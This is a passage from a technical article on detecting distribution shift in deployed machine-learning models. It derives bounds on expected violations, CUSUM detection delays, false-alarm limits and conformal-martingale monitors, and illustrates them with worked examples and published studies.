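But a limit per trajectory is not enough for the formula E[V] = p1 × E[N], which requires that the probability of a violation at each step never exceed p1, whatever happened on earlier steps. A trajectory limit of 0.05 allows a 5% chance that every step after the onset is a violation. Once a few violations have occurred, the probability of another may be close to 1. Using the formula therefore requires a limit on each step's distribution given the past.

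### The same shift, very different damage

A limit on the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much the shift will harm a particular model. The table gives the full results of Lee's pandemic study, in which eight supply-chain classifiers were subject to the same shift.

| What the model predicts | Share of feature importance in the top feature | Coverage lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
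| Payment terms | 54.2% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 50.7% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point (per item) | 48.8% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms (per item) | 28.9% | 11.3 |
| Plant (per item) | 23.9% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms (per sale) | 23.7% | 8.5 |

For payment terms, coverage after the change was 13.7%, so the violation rate p1 was about 0.86. For the sales office, p1 was about 0.001. Three standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, but their readings barely correlated with the coverage lost (rank correlation at most 0.19). Any single limit on input shift would have to allow for the worst model, which would make it useless for the best one.

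The scores were far more informative. On the tasks that failed badly, the KS distance between the calibration and test scores was 0.68 to 0.96, roughly the size of the coverage loss. However, computing the scores requires true values from after the change.

Lee looked for an earlier warning sign and found one in how heavily a model depends on its most important feature. Two of the models that failed badly relied mainly on the sales document number, which is new for each new document. The sales-office model also had a dominant feature, but its second most important feature was the sales organisation, whose values changed much less.

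Across 16 tasks from nine domains, the top feature's share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the coverage lost. The share is a useful warning for the gradient-boosted models in the study, but the correlation was much weaker for random forests and neural networks. The share also can't bound p1, since a model with a 42.6% share lost 0.1 points of coverage, while one with a 47.3% share lost 71.2 points.

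### Where a limit can come from

Operating conditions are often the best source, because they give a likelihood ratio. Suppose that one in a thousand calibration steps was foggy and that the worst case is continuous fog. If foggy steps look the same as they did in calibration, every outcome is at most 1,000 times more probable than before. This gives the limit of 1,000 in Example B, and so a p1 of one in a thousand. The argument does not hold if the fog is thicker than any in the calibration data.

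A sensor's physical properties can limit the shift directly. If its design keeps drift from moving the mean score in Example A by more than 0.5, then p1 is at most 0.217. No bound based on a general distance between distributions is this tight, because it must also allow for shifts that the sensor can't produce. The bound from the sensor's design holds only if the engineer is right about both the form and the size of the drift.

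Stress tests can measure p1 without estimating a distance between distributions. If 2,995 independent test steps under the changed conditions produce no violation, p1 is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. Estimating the distribution of the scores to within 0.001 everywhere, at the same confidence, would take about 1.8 million steps by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

Direct tests also avoid counting harmless shifts. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the trajectories became very unlikely under the original data distribution, but the pole stayed safely upright. On average, the controller handled changes in mass well but did worse under stronger gravity. Such tests cover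 only the conditions chosen for simulation.

Cauchois and colleagues suggest using variation within the existing validation data to set the divergence limit. Their procedure picks random directions in the input space and, along each one, finds the slice of data of at least a minimum size where coverage is worst. It then raises the threshold until coverage is on target for most directions, and converts that threshold into a divergence limit. They call the method well motivated but heuristic.

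This approach assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the data. When Lee repeated the analysis with models trained on 2018 data and tested on late 2019, the coverage losses were between 6 and 143 times smaller than during the pandemic, so a limit based on ordinary years would have been far too low for the pandemic. Even careful attempts to reproduce the same conditions cause some shift. Cauchois and colleagues cite new test sets that other researchers built for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks. Although the researchers followed the original procedures, error rates rose by 50 to 100% on the new sets.

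### When there is no limit

Lin and colleagues argue that assuming a bounded shift may be unrealistic for real-world systems. They instead use the self-correcting threshold, whose guarantee covers only the long run. With a step size of 0.01 and a target of 0.1, the share of violations differs from the target by at most 91 divided by the number of steps. After 910 steps, the share could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. All 26 exposed steps of Example A could be violations without breaking the guarantee.

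Without a limit on the violation rate after the change, the only safe value of p1 is 1. The expected number of violations is then at most the average exposure, which is 26 in Example A instead of 10.2. A business that can tolerate 26 missed forecasts may find this acceptable. For a system that can't survive one violation, neither the mean-delay bound nor the latency bound gives a useful guarantee, because even an ideal monitor leaves one exposed step.

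A weaker guarantee still holds, because the number of violations can't exceed the number of exposed steps. The chance of more than L violations is therefore at most δ, the chance that the exposure lasts longer than L steps. This is enough for a system that can tolerate L bad steps in a row, as an aircraft on approach is assumed to tolerate a few seconds of bad position data. The bound on the delay must hold for every shift the system might meet.

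## Bounding how long detection takes

A stricter limit on false alarms makes a monitor slower to detect a shift, so a bound on the delay means little unless the limit is also given. Engineers state that limit as an average time between false alarms, or as the probability of a false alarm during one mission or over unlimited time. The choice affects the size of the delay bound and whether it grows with the age of the system.

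### The CUSUM recursion

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to the statistician E. S. Page. Factories already used Walter Shewhart's control charts, which raise an alarm when the latest observation falls outside set limits. Those charts ignore all earlier observations and can therefore take a long time to find a small change. CUSUM adds up the evidence instead. It needs to know the distribution of the observations before the change, f0, and after it, f1:

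1. Start a statistic W at 0.
2. At each step, compute the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation x, which is ln(f1(x)/f0(x)). It is positive if x is more probable after the change than before.
3. Add this number to W. If the result is negative, set W to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a fixed level b.

In one line, W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln(f1(x_n)/f0(x_n))).

In Example A with a shift of 1, the log-likelihood ratio of a score is the score minus 0.5. Four scores might update W like this:

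| Step | Score | Evidence | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The evidence averages −0.5 per step before the change and +0.5 per step after it. The second figure is the KL divergence of the changed distribution from the old one. Without the reset in step 3, the sum would be near −500 after 1,000 normal steps and would take about 1,000 steps after a change to return to zero. With the reset, W is the largest total of evidence over every possible onset so far.

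### Expected delay for a given average run length

With an alarm level of b, the average run length (ARL) is at least e^b. The proof uses the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R, which starts at 0 and follows R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × f1(x_n)/f0(x_n). While nothing changes, the likelihood ratio averages 1 and R grows by 1 per step on average, so its expected value at the alarm equals the expected number of steps. R is the sum of the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets, while CUSUM uses only the largest, so R is at least e^b when W reaches b. The expected number of steps is therefore at least e^b.

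For an ARL of a million, b = ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 is enough. After the change, W climbs 0.5 per step on average, so it needs about 13.8/0.5 = 28 steps. The general formula is

expected delay ≈ ln(ARL) / KL.

Gary Lorden, and later Tze Leung Lai, proved that no monitor can beat this formula as the ARL grows towards infinity. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case expected delay, in Lorden's sense, for any ARL. His proof requires independent observations and known distributions.

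At a finite ARL, the formula is only an approximation. David Siegmund's more precise approximation also gives a delay of 28 steps at b = 13.8, but it puts the true ARL at about 6.4 million. If the engineer lowers the level until the ARL is a million, the delay drops to about 24 steps. Halme and Koivunen explain that simulation is the usual way to find that level.

The three-in-a-row rule from the first section leaves the system exposed for 26 steps, with an ARL of only 1,110. CUSUM with the same ARL needs about 11 steps, partly because it uses the full value of every score, not just whether the score was a violation. In Example A, each tenfold increase in the ARL adds only about 4.6 steps to CUSUM's delay. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen with a shift of 0.5, the worst-case delay grew linearly with ln(ARL), at the predicted slope of eight steps per unit.

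By the identity for expected violations, 28 exposed steps lead to about 11 expected violations. This figure depends on the shift being at least as large as the one CUSUM is designed for. If the real shift is 0.5 and the monitor is designed for a shift of 1, the evidence after the change averages zero, and the delay rises from 28 steps to about 220. A shift larger than 1 shortens the delay.

### When the data trigger the change

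Lorden's criterion takes the worst case over both the onset and the history before it, while Pollak's takes the worst case over the onset only. Lorden's uses the expected value of A − ν + 1, where A is the alarm step and ν is the onset, and counts an alarm before the onset as zero. Pollak's uses the expected value of A − ν, averaged over the histories with no alarm before the onset, so 1 must be added to get the number of exposed steps.

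For CUSUM the two criteria agree after this correction, because the worst history leaves W at 0, which is also the state of a new monitor. Halme and Koivunen compared CUSUM with three other procedures, all set to an ARL of 1,000, and found that each had its longest delay when the change came at the first step. CUSUM's longest delay was the shortest of the four, though the other procedures were faster when the change came later.

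The criteria can differ widely for monitors whose state depends on the past in other ways. Suppose a delivery robot speeds up after a calm spell, a period of small prediction errors. The higher speed changes the data, so this feedback loop starts the change exactly when recent data have looked safe. Suppose also that the monitor saves power in calm spells by checking only one step in ten, and stays in this mode until the alarm. Calm spells make up 5% of the time, and the monitor needs 28 checks to find a change.

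At any fixed onset, the average exposure is 0.95 × 28 + 0.05 × 280, or about 41 steps, which is the value of Pollak's criterion. But the robot's behaviour makes every onset fall in a calm spell, where the average exposure is 280 steps, the value of Lorden's criterion.

Lorden's bound, D, covers such loops for a simple reason:

1. Fix everything that happened before the onset. If past data trigger the change, this history settles whether the change begins now.
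2. From the onset, the data follow the changed distribution, so the expected exposure given this history is at most D.
3. Average over all histories, using whatever rule links the past to the onset. An average of numbers that are each at most D is also at most D.

Pollak's bound fails at step 2 because it limits only the average delay over histories, and a feedback loop can select the worst ones. Neither bound covers a loop that also affects the data after the onset, such as when the robot keeps adjusting its speed as its errors grow. The engineer then needs a delay bound that holds for every distribution the loop can produce.

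### Latency over a mission of fixed length

An ARL of a million does not limit the chance of a false alarm in a given mission. A monitor that raises an alarm at step 1 half of the time, and otherwise at step 2,000,000, has an ARL of about a million but is useless. CUSUM does limit this chance, to at most T × e^(−b) within T steps. With b = 13.8 and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 1%.

Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, require the probability of a false alarm during a mission of T steps to be at most δF. Under that constraint, they look for the smallest latency such that the probability of a longer exposure is at most δD for every onset that leaves at least that many steps before the mission ends.

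They prove that, for long missions, the latency of any monitor is at least about

(1/K) × [ln T + ln(1/δF) + ln(1 − δF − δD)].

Here K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio f1/f0 under the changed distribution. K is larger than the KL divergence. In Example A, K is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.5. With T = 10,000 and both error levels at 0.01, the sum in brackets is 9.21 + 4.61 − 0.02, so the bound is about 14 steps.

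Their monitor is CUSUM with a level that rises over time. At step n the level is

β_n = ln(ζ(r) × n^r / δF),

where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/k^r over all whole numbers k. For each possible starting step k, the chance that the evidence gathered from k onwards ever reaches β_k without a change is at most δF/(ζ(r) k^r). These chances add up to δF. The designer does not need to know the length of the mission.

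For the latency, Huang and Veeravalli prove the upper bound

latency ≤ [ln(1/δD) + θ β_T] / |Λ(θ)|, for any θ between 0 and 1,

where Λ(θ) is the logarithm of the average of (f0/f1)^θ under the changed distribution. In Example A, |Λ(θ)| is θ(1 − θ)/2. With r = 1.5, the level at the end of the mission is 19.4. The best choice of θ is about 0.30, which gives a latency of at most 99 steps.

Part of the gap between 14 and 99 comes from the general formula, which relies on an inequality that holds for any pair of distributions. In Example A, the evidence from d changed steps is normal with mean d/2 and variance d, and the chance that it is still below 19.4 falls under 1% at d = 81. The rising level also adds steps. If the engineer knows the length of the mission, the constant level 13.8 meets the same false-alarm limit, and the same calculation gives 66 steps.

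The lower bound of 14 can also be improved. Liu and colleagues prove a lemma that holds at any mission length. Suppose that every onset between steps t and 2t − d must lead to an alarm within d steps, with probability at least q, while the probability of a false alarm stays below α. Then

d × KL ≥ q × ln(⌊t/d⌋/α) − ln 2,

where ⌊t/d⌋ is t/d rounded down. The proof cuts the steps from t to 2t into windows of d steps. The false-alarm probabilities of all the windows add up to at most α, so at least one window has a tiny share. If a change begins there, the monitor must still raise its alarm in that window with probability q, and it has only d changed observations to tell the two cases apart.

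For a mission of 10,000 steps, t is 5,000. With both error levels at 0.01, q is 0.98, which allows a 1% chance of an alarm before the onset and a 1% chance of one that comes too late. With these values, the inequality in Example A fails for every d up to 18, so no monitor has a latency below 19 steps.

| Latency in Example A (shift of 1, 10,000 steps, both error levels 0.01) | Steps |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any monitor, long-mission formula | 14 |
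| Lower bound for any monitor, from the lemma | 19 |
| Upper bound for CUSUM with a constant level, normal scores | 66 |
| Upper bound for CUSUM with a rising level, normal scores | 81 |
| Upper bound for CUSUM with a rising level, general formula | 99 |

The lemma gives a quick check of whether a required latency is possible. Example B used ten exposed steps in a mission of 10,000. To guarantee a latency of ten steps at these error levels, the observations must have a KL divergence of at least 0.99 per step, which for a normal signal is a shift of 1.4 standard deviations. With a shift of one standard deviation, no monitor can guarantee a latency of ten steps, even in a mission of 80 steps.

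A latency of 99 steps also limits the number of violations. In Example A, if the steps are independent, the chance of more than 50 violations during the exposure is at most about 1.7%. This includes one percentage point for the chance that the exposure lasts longer than 99 steps. The upper bounds in the table use only evidence gathered after the onset, so they hold for every history before it, as in Lorden's criterion.

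All of these upper bounds assume that the engineer knows f0 and f1. Huang and Veeravalli also analyse a monitor that requires neither distribution, only a limit on how widely the observations spread around their mean. It compares the average before each possible onset with the average after it. In Example A, its proven latency is about 1,190 steps, provided the change comes after roughly the first 1,190 steps, which the monitor needs as a sample of normal data.

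### A false-alarm limit for unlimited time

Some operators want the probability of ever raising a false alarm to stay below a fixed level α, however long the system runs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, recommend this limit when the consequences of a false alarm are unacceptable, and the ARL when a system can tolerate occasional false alarms. A monitor with a finite ARL, such as CUSUM with a constant level, cannot keep that probability below α because it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

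Under this limit, as the first section noted, the delay has to grow with the onset time. The monitor has a total false-alarm probability of α to spend over infinitely many steps, so the share for any one stretch of time must shrink towards zero as the system ages. With less probability to spend, it needs more evidence. Liu and colleagues use their lemma to prove that, for every large t, some onset between t and 2t has an expected delay of at least about

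(1 − α)² × ln(t/α) / (4 KL).

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a sharper result about the shortest fixed window in which a monitor finds the change with probability at least 1 − δ, for every onset between a fixed fraction of N and N itself. As N grows, this window approaches ln(N)/KL, even if the monitor knows both distributions. The values of α and δ affect only terms that become negligible relative to ln(N)/KL.

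Huang and Veeravalli's rising level also satisfies the unlimited-time requirement because it does not depend on the mission's length. The table compares their rule, with r = 1.5 and δF = 0.01, to the best possible growth in Example A.

| Onset | ln(onset)/KL | Average climb to the rising level |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 steps | 39 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 28 steps | 53 steps |
| 1,000,000,000 | 41 steps | 73 steps |

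The middle column leaves out the fixed delay from the 1% false-alarm limit, which would add about nine steps to each entry. Detection therefore takes only modestly longer in a system that has run for a billion steps, as long as the monitor can start collecting evidence afresh at any step.

A monitor without this ability takes much longer to detect a shift. Liu and colleagues prove that if the gambler from the first section makes the same bet at every step, and that bet loses money during normal operation, the expected delay grows in proportion to the onset time. The gambler first has to win back everything lost since the start.

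### Delay bounds without known distributions

A *conformal martingale* is a gambler's wealth that grows or shrinks with the ranks of new scores among earlier ones. Ranks behave the same way for any continuous score distribution, so the monitor needs no model of the data. Liu and colleagues published a version in October 2026 that compares each new score with a fixed reference set from normal operation:

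1. Compute the rank p of the new score, which is the share of reference scores at or below it. While nothing changes, p averages about 0.5.
2. Bet on p being above or below 0.5. A bet of size η, between −1 and 1, multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ(η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε). Here κ is a scaling constant, and ε is a charge for the error that comes from having a limited reference set.
3. Divide the starting wealth among all possible start times. Each share stays in cash until its start time and then begins to bet with no memory of earlier data.
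4. Raise an alarm when the total wealth reaches 1/α.

Step 3 keeps the delay short after a long normal period. The share of wealth that starts at the onset has lost nothing, but it is small because the starting wealth is split across all possible start times. After t0 normal steps, making up for this takes about ln t0 + 2 ln ln t0 of additional evidence.

Their synthetic tests used the scores of Example A, which are standard normal until their mean rises by 1 after t0 normal steps. The reference set held 1,000 scores, α was 0.05, and each onset was tested in 100 runs. When the shift came at the start, the median detection delay was 22 rounds for the new monitor and 24 for an earlier conditional martingale by Shalev Shaer and colleagues. When it came after 4,000 normal rounds, the medians were 54 and 216. The new monitor detected 90% of these late shifts within 72 rounds, while the earlier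 one needed 245.

They also ran both monitors on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as noise and blur. The monitors used only an image classifier's uncertainty about each picture, so they needed no labels. After 8,000 clean images, the median delay at the strongest corruption level was 51 rounds for the new monitor and 245 for the earlier one. Digital corruptions, the hardest group, took the new monitor 131 rounds and the earlier one 426. After only 125 clean images, the earlier monitor was slightly faster, at 28 rounds against 33.

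The theorem behind the new monitor gives a far larger number. It measures the strength of a shift by Δ, the distance between the average rank after the change and 0.5, minus the average charge ε. The expected number of exposed steps is then at most

(20/Δ²) ln(1/α) + (40/Δ²) ln(40/Δ²) + 192/Δ² + (20/Δ²)(ln(t0 + 3) + 2 ln ln(t0 + 3)).

In the synthetic test, the average rank after the shift is 0.760. The charge depends on the band level, which is the accepted probability that the reference set is less accurate than ε allows. The synthetic tests used a band level of 0.1, so ε is 0.039 and Δ is 0.222. After 4,000 normal rounds, the four parts of the bound are:

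| Part of the bound | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the false-alarm limit requires | 1,200 |
| Learning which bet to make | 5,500 |
| Random fluctuations and constants | 3,900 |
| Not knowing when the change will come | 5,100 |
| Total | 15,700 |

The proven bound is about 280 times the measured average of 56 rounds. Most of the difference comes from how the proof treats wealth growth. It uses a single small, safe bet, whose log-wealth is guaranteed to grow by at least Δ²/5, or 0.0098, per round. Only a quarter of that growth covers the false-alarm limit and the unknown onset, and another quarter covers learning the bet. In the experiments, the log-wealth of the best constant bet grew by about 0.26 per round, more than 100 times the 0.0025 in each quarter.

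The same calculation with the measured growth rate of 0.26 per round gives a realistic delay of about 81 rounds. The monitor needs 3.0 units of log-wealth for the false-alarm limit, 12.9 for the unknown onset and about 5.1 for learning the bet. The measured delay is even shorter, probably because shares that start just before or after the onset also contribute.

In Example A, multiplying the proven bound on the delay by the post-change violation rate gives about 6,100 expected violations, while using the measured delay gives about 22. The smaller figure comes from simulations of one shift with independent scores, so it is no guarantee for other shifts. The theorem holds for every shift of the same strength Δ. It also holds when past data trigger the shift, because its proof counts only wealth earned after the change. If the shift comes after 4,000 normal rounds, the theorem implies that the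 exposure exceeds about 16,000 rounds with probability at most 1%.

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the reference set is accurate to within ε. Including the 10% chance that it isn't, the proven limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is 14.5%. In the tests with an abrupt change, the new monitor raised an alarm before the change in 0.2% of runs.

In September 2026, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas showed that a conformal monitor can in principle match the best possible delay. Their monitor has no reference set and ranks each score among all the scores so far. Older monitors of this type can be very slow. In one of the paper's examples, the delay exceeds 9% of the onset time, with a probability that approaches 1 as the onset gets later. In another, under an ARL limit, the delay grows at least as fast as the square root of the ARL. For an ARL of a million, the square root is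 1,000 and the natural logarithm is 13.8.

Their solution also restarts the betting at every step. In addition, it uses recent ranks to estimate which scores have become more common, then reorders the ranks so that those scores count as high. The delay then approaches ln(onset)/KL under a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and ln(ARL)/KL under an ARL limit. These leading terms are the same as for the best monitor that knows both distributions. Under the first limit, the monitor also achieves the shortest possible detection window.

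These results describe what happens as the onset time and the ARL grow without limit, so they do not give the number of steps detection would take in a particular mission. The simulations test a simpler version that does not learn the reordering. With a shift of 1.2 and a 5% false-alarm limit, this version detected the shift about 350 times faster than the older method at the latest onset. Each run stopped at six times the onset time, so the real difference may be larger.

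These results require the change to come late. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if it comes at a fixed early step, no monitor that limits false alarms for every possible distribution can reliably detect every change. A stream that changes after 50 steps differs only in its first 50 observations from one that followed the new distribution all along, and any alarm on the second stream would be false. For some changes, the monitor's chance of ever raising an alarm is barely above α.

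A system that might change soon after launch therefore needs normal data from before the launch, like the reference set of Liu and colleagues. The size of that set determines which shifts the bound covers. With 1,000 reference scores and a band level of 0.1, Δ is negative for any mean shift below about 0.14 standard deviations, so the theorem gives no bound on the delay for those shifts. Bounding the delay for the smallest shift in Example A, 0.1, would require about 1,900 reference scores.

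## Choosing a signal that shows the harm

The delay bounds in the previous section describe how quickly a monitor detects a change in its signal, such as input images, the model's confidence or a record of past violations. The harm bounds describe violations, so multiplying an exposure by p1 is valid only if the shift that raises the violation rate to p1 also changes the monitored signal enough to trigger the alarm that soon.

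### Harm without an alarm, and an alarm without harm

Suppose the demand forecast in Example A uses the day of the week, the price and the weather, and the monitor watches only these inputs. A competitor then opens next door. Prices and weather look the same, but customers respond to them differently, and the violation rate rises from 0.1 to 0.389. Because the input distribution hasn't changed, the KL divergence is zero and ln(ARL)/KL is infinite. The alarm still comes eventually, but only by chance. For a monitor with an ARL of a million that starts afresh at the onset, the average exposure is a million steps, with 389,000 expected violations. A better detection algorithm can't help, because the inputs contain no evidence of the change.

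Model confidence also misses harm that occurs without a change in the inputs, because the model computes confidence from the inputs. Even when the inputs do change, confidence can rise as accuracy falls. In the pandemic study, Lee found that the models that failed badly became more certain of their predictions.

An alarm can also sound when a shift does little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated two classes of points whose centres are four standard deviations apart, and cut the share of one class from 70% to 30%. A CUSUM monitor of the class labels with an ARL of a million would raise its alarm after about 41 steps. But the classes are so far apart that the error rate of the best classifier for the original mix rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%. The system would switch to its fallback to avoid about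 one extra error per hundred decisions.

### What ties a signal to the violations

A signal shows the harm if, for each of its values, the probability of a violation is the same before and after the change. The violation rate can then rise only if the signal's distribution changes, and by the data-processing inequality, the signal's KL divergence is at least as large as that of the violations. In Example A, the violation rate rises from 0.1 to 0.389, which gives the violations a KL divergence of 0.292 per step. Any signal that meets the condition has at least that much divergence, so a monitor that knows the signal's distributions needs at most about 47 steps to detect the change at an ARL of a million. The competitor breaks the condition because the same price and weather now lead to more violations.

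When the signal is the full input, this condition amounts to assuming *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but their relation to the true value does not. The opposite assumption is *label shift*, in which the mix of true values changes but the distribution of inputs for each true value stays the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) relies on this assumption to detect changes without true labels. For instance, if more patients have a disease, more patients show its symptoms, so the change is visible in the inputs.

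Podkopaev and Ramdas object that both assumptions are unverifiable and often unrealistic. During an epidemic, for example, the share of infected patients changes, but the symptoms may change too, because of mutations or partially effective vaccines.

The table compares the three signals that engineers use most.

| Signal | What the engineer assumes | How to test the assumption | What the monitor misses |
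|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs or model confidence | Every harmful shift changes the inputs | Compare the signal with the violations in past or simulated shifts | A new relation between inputs and true values |
| Observed violations | True values arrive, and soon | Measure how late they arrive and for how many steps | Harm done before enough violations have built up, and increases within the tolerance |
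| Estimated violations | The error estimate still ranks cases correctly | Label a random sample and compare | A new relation between inputs and true values, and errors that the estimate rates as unlikely |

### Monitoring observed violations

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly. Their method works with any bounded loss, including a violation count:

1. From labelled calibration data, compute an upper limit on the model's normal average loss.
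2. After each new true value, update a lower limit on the average loss since deployment. This limit comes from a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that holds at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a chosen tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two limits. A false alarm here includes any alarm about a harmless shift, so the guarantee still applies after the data have changed.

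In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was given corrupted images, with the alarm's tolerance set at 10 percentage points. Moving the digit within the image was the only corruption that consistently set off the alarm, although a person would probably find it the least troublesome. In another experiment, fog was added to photographs, and the alarm monitored the coverage of prediction sets with a 90% target. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently set it off.

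They also ran conformal martingales on a two-class problem with overlapping classes, where the second class made up 25% of the original data. Its share drifted from 10% to 45% in one test and from 50% to 85% in another. The classifier's error rate was 12.7% on the original data, about 18% at the end of the first test, and about 29% at the end of the second. The martingales behaved similarly in both tests because they measure how much the data have changed since monitoring began, and the two drifts are the same size.

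Testing for harm can also miss harmful shifts. In Example A, a tolerance of 5 percentage points lets the violation rate stay at 0.15 indefinitely, 50% more violations than promised. In Example B, a test with any tolerance above 0.001 would classify the catastrophic shift as harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a relative tolerance, such as twice the normal rate, which suits rare violations better. But the engineer must then estimate the normal rate, and showing that it is below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million steps without a violation.

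Averaging since deployment also delays the alarm. After 10,000 normal steps in Example A, a violation rate of 0.389 takes about 2,100 steps to raise the overall average above 0.15. About 810 violations occur during those steps, while the tested hypothesis is still true and the false-alarm limit therefore makes an alarm unlikely. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average over all steps so far, so a late change delays its alarm too.

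The remedy, as in the previous section, is to start a new test at every step. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Lorden's result that if each new test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the ARL is at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to the same problem and shows that its expected delay depends inversely on the increase in average loss, so it detects more harmful shifts sooner.

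### Monitoring the current violation rate

Timans and colleagues test the current rate instead of the average since deployment. Their monitor works like the gambler in the first section, here betting that the rate exceeds a limit ε. Each step multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is the loss on that step and λ is the size of the bet. In Example A, with ε = 0.1 and the best bet for m = 1, a violation multiplies the wealth by 3.89 and any other step multiplies it by 0.68. The test allows any dependence between steps.

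With a fixed bet, the delay would grow with the time before the change, so Timans and colleagues adjust the bet. It is zero when the recent violation rate is at or below the limit, and grows as the rate rises above it. They also set the bet from a sliding window of recent data, which makes the monitor react faster but increases the chance of false alarms when those data are misleading.

The betting monitor was tested on three tasks, each with 10% limits on errors and on false alarms. The first task was to detect images from a foreign dataset as they became more common. The second was to classify land use in satellite images from 2013 to 2017 with a model trained on earlier years. The third was to predict the wear of a ship's gas turbine from about 12,000 recordings with a model trained on its healthy state. On each task, the simple running average of past errors raised too many false alarms.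 Among the methods that kept false alarms within the limit, the betting monitor had the shortest delays.

Two of their settings affect the number of exposed decisions. The monitor doesn't test during the first 100 observations, so if a shift occurs at the start of deployment, Example A would have about 39 violations before testing begins. They also found that batching observations shortens the delay, but they count the delay in batches, so a delay of 20 batches of ten is 200 exposed decisions.

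### Estimating violations when labels are missing

A lender learns whether a borrower defaults only months after approving the loan. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing errors with estimates:

1. Train a second model to predict the main model's error from the input.
2. On labelled calibration data, choose one cut-off for large true errors and another for large estimated errors. At most 20% of the flagged cases, those above the second cut-off, may be false flags, meaning that their true error is small. Within that limit, flag as many of the large errors as possible.
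3. During operation, track the share of flagged cases with a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when this share, after subtracting the false flags found in calibration and a margin for statistical error, exceeds its normal level.

This works because the second model only has to rank cases roughly. In their tests, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, the share of false flags after a shift almost always stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

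Amoukou and colleagues generated 7,273 shifts from four tabular datasets. Their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that tracks the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers judged each monitor against a version of itself that uses the true errors. By that standard, 2,971 shifts were harmful for the first monitor and 1,218 for the second.

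The results were weaker on natural shifts. Models were trained on 2014 census data from individual US states to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested on other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 steps after onset, with 1.9% false alarms. The simpler monitor detected 1%. The 430-step average can't be used as the average exposure in the formula for expected violations because it excludes the 52% of harmful shifts that the monitor missed.

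The false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags do not become more common during operation than they were in calibration. It does not cover missed harm. When the competitor opens next door, the inputs stay the same, so the share of flagged cases does too, and the change does not trigger an alarm. The assumption still holds because more of the flagged cases now have large errors, so the guarantee remains valid even though the monitor misses the change.

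Labelling a random sample of cases covers this gap. If staff check one decision in ten in Example A, a CUSUM monitor of the checked decisions has a tenth of the evidence per step. With its ARL set to a million, it takes about 470 steps to raise an alarm. About 180 violations occur in that time, compared with 389,000 for the input monitor. An engineer can run both monitors and raise an alarm when either one does. To keep the combined ARL at a million, each needs an ARL of two million, which raises its alarm level by only ln 2, or 0.7.

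### The floor for a monitor that uses only violations

Observed violations are the signal most directly tied to the harm, but the evidence consists of the harm itself. In CUSUM, each violation adds ln(p1/e0) to the evidence, and each step without a violation subtracts ln((1 − e0)/(1 − p1)). The KL divergence per step is therefore

KL = p1 ln(p1/e0) − (1 − p1) ln((1 − e0)/(1 − p1)).

For a large ARL, no monitor has a worst-case expected exposure below about ln(ARL)/KL. Multiplying by p1 gives the expected violations. The second term only reduces the KL divergence, so KL is at most p1 ln(p1/e0), and therefore, to first order,

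E[V] ≥ ln(ARL) / ln(p1/e0).

In other words, the violations must supply all the evidence that the false-alarm limit requires, and each one supplies a fixed amount.

| ARL of one million | Example A (m = 1) | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from one violation | 1.36 | 6.91 |
| Floor on expected violations | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Exposure estimated by ln(ARL)/KL | 47 steps | 2,340 steps |
| Expected violations at that exposure | 18 | 2.3 |

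CUSUM on the full scores allows about 11 violations in Example A, so recording only whether each forecast missed, and not by how much, adds about seven.

The floor is an approximation for large ARLs, and in Example B it is too high. Violations there occur once in a million steps when nothing changes, so a monitor that alarms at the first violation has an ARL of exactly one million. It leaves 1,000 exposed steps on average and allows one violation. This rule is CUSUM with a low alarm level, so by Moustakides's theorem no other monitor that uses only violations has a smaller worst-case delay at that ARL. At an ARL of about 146 million, CUSUM needs two violations within about 6,900 steps of each other to raise an alarm.

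Whichever figure applies, a monitor that uses only violations can't prevent the first accident, only later ones.

### The cost of late labels

Labels that arrive d steps late delay the alarm by d steps, so the expected number of violations becomes

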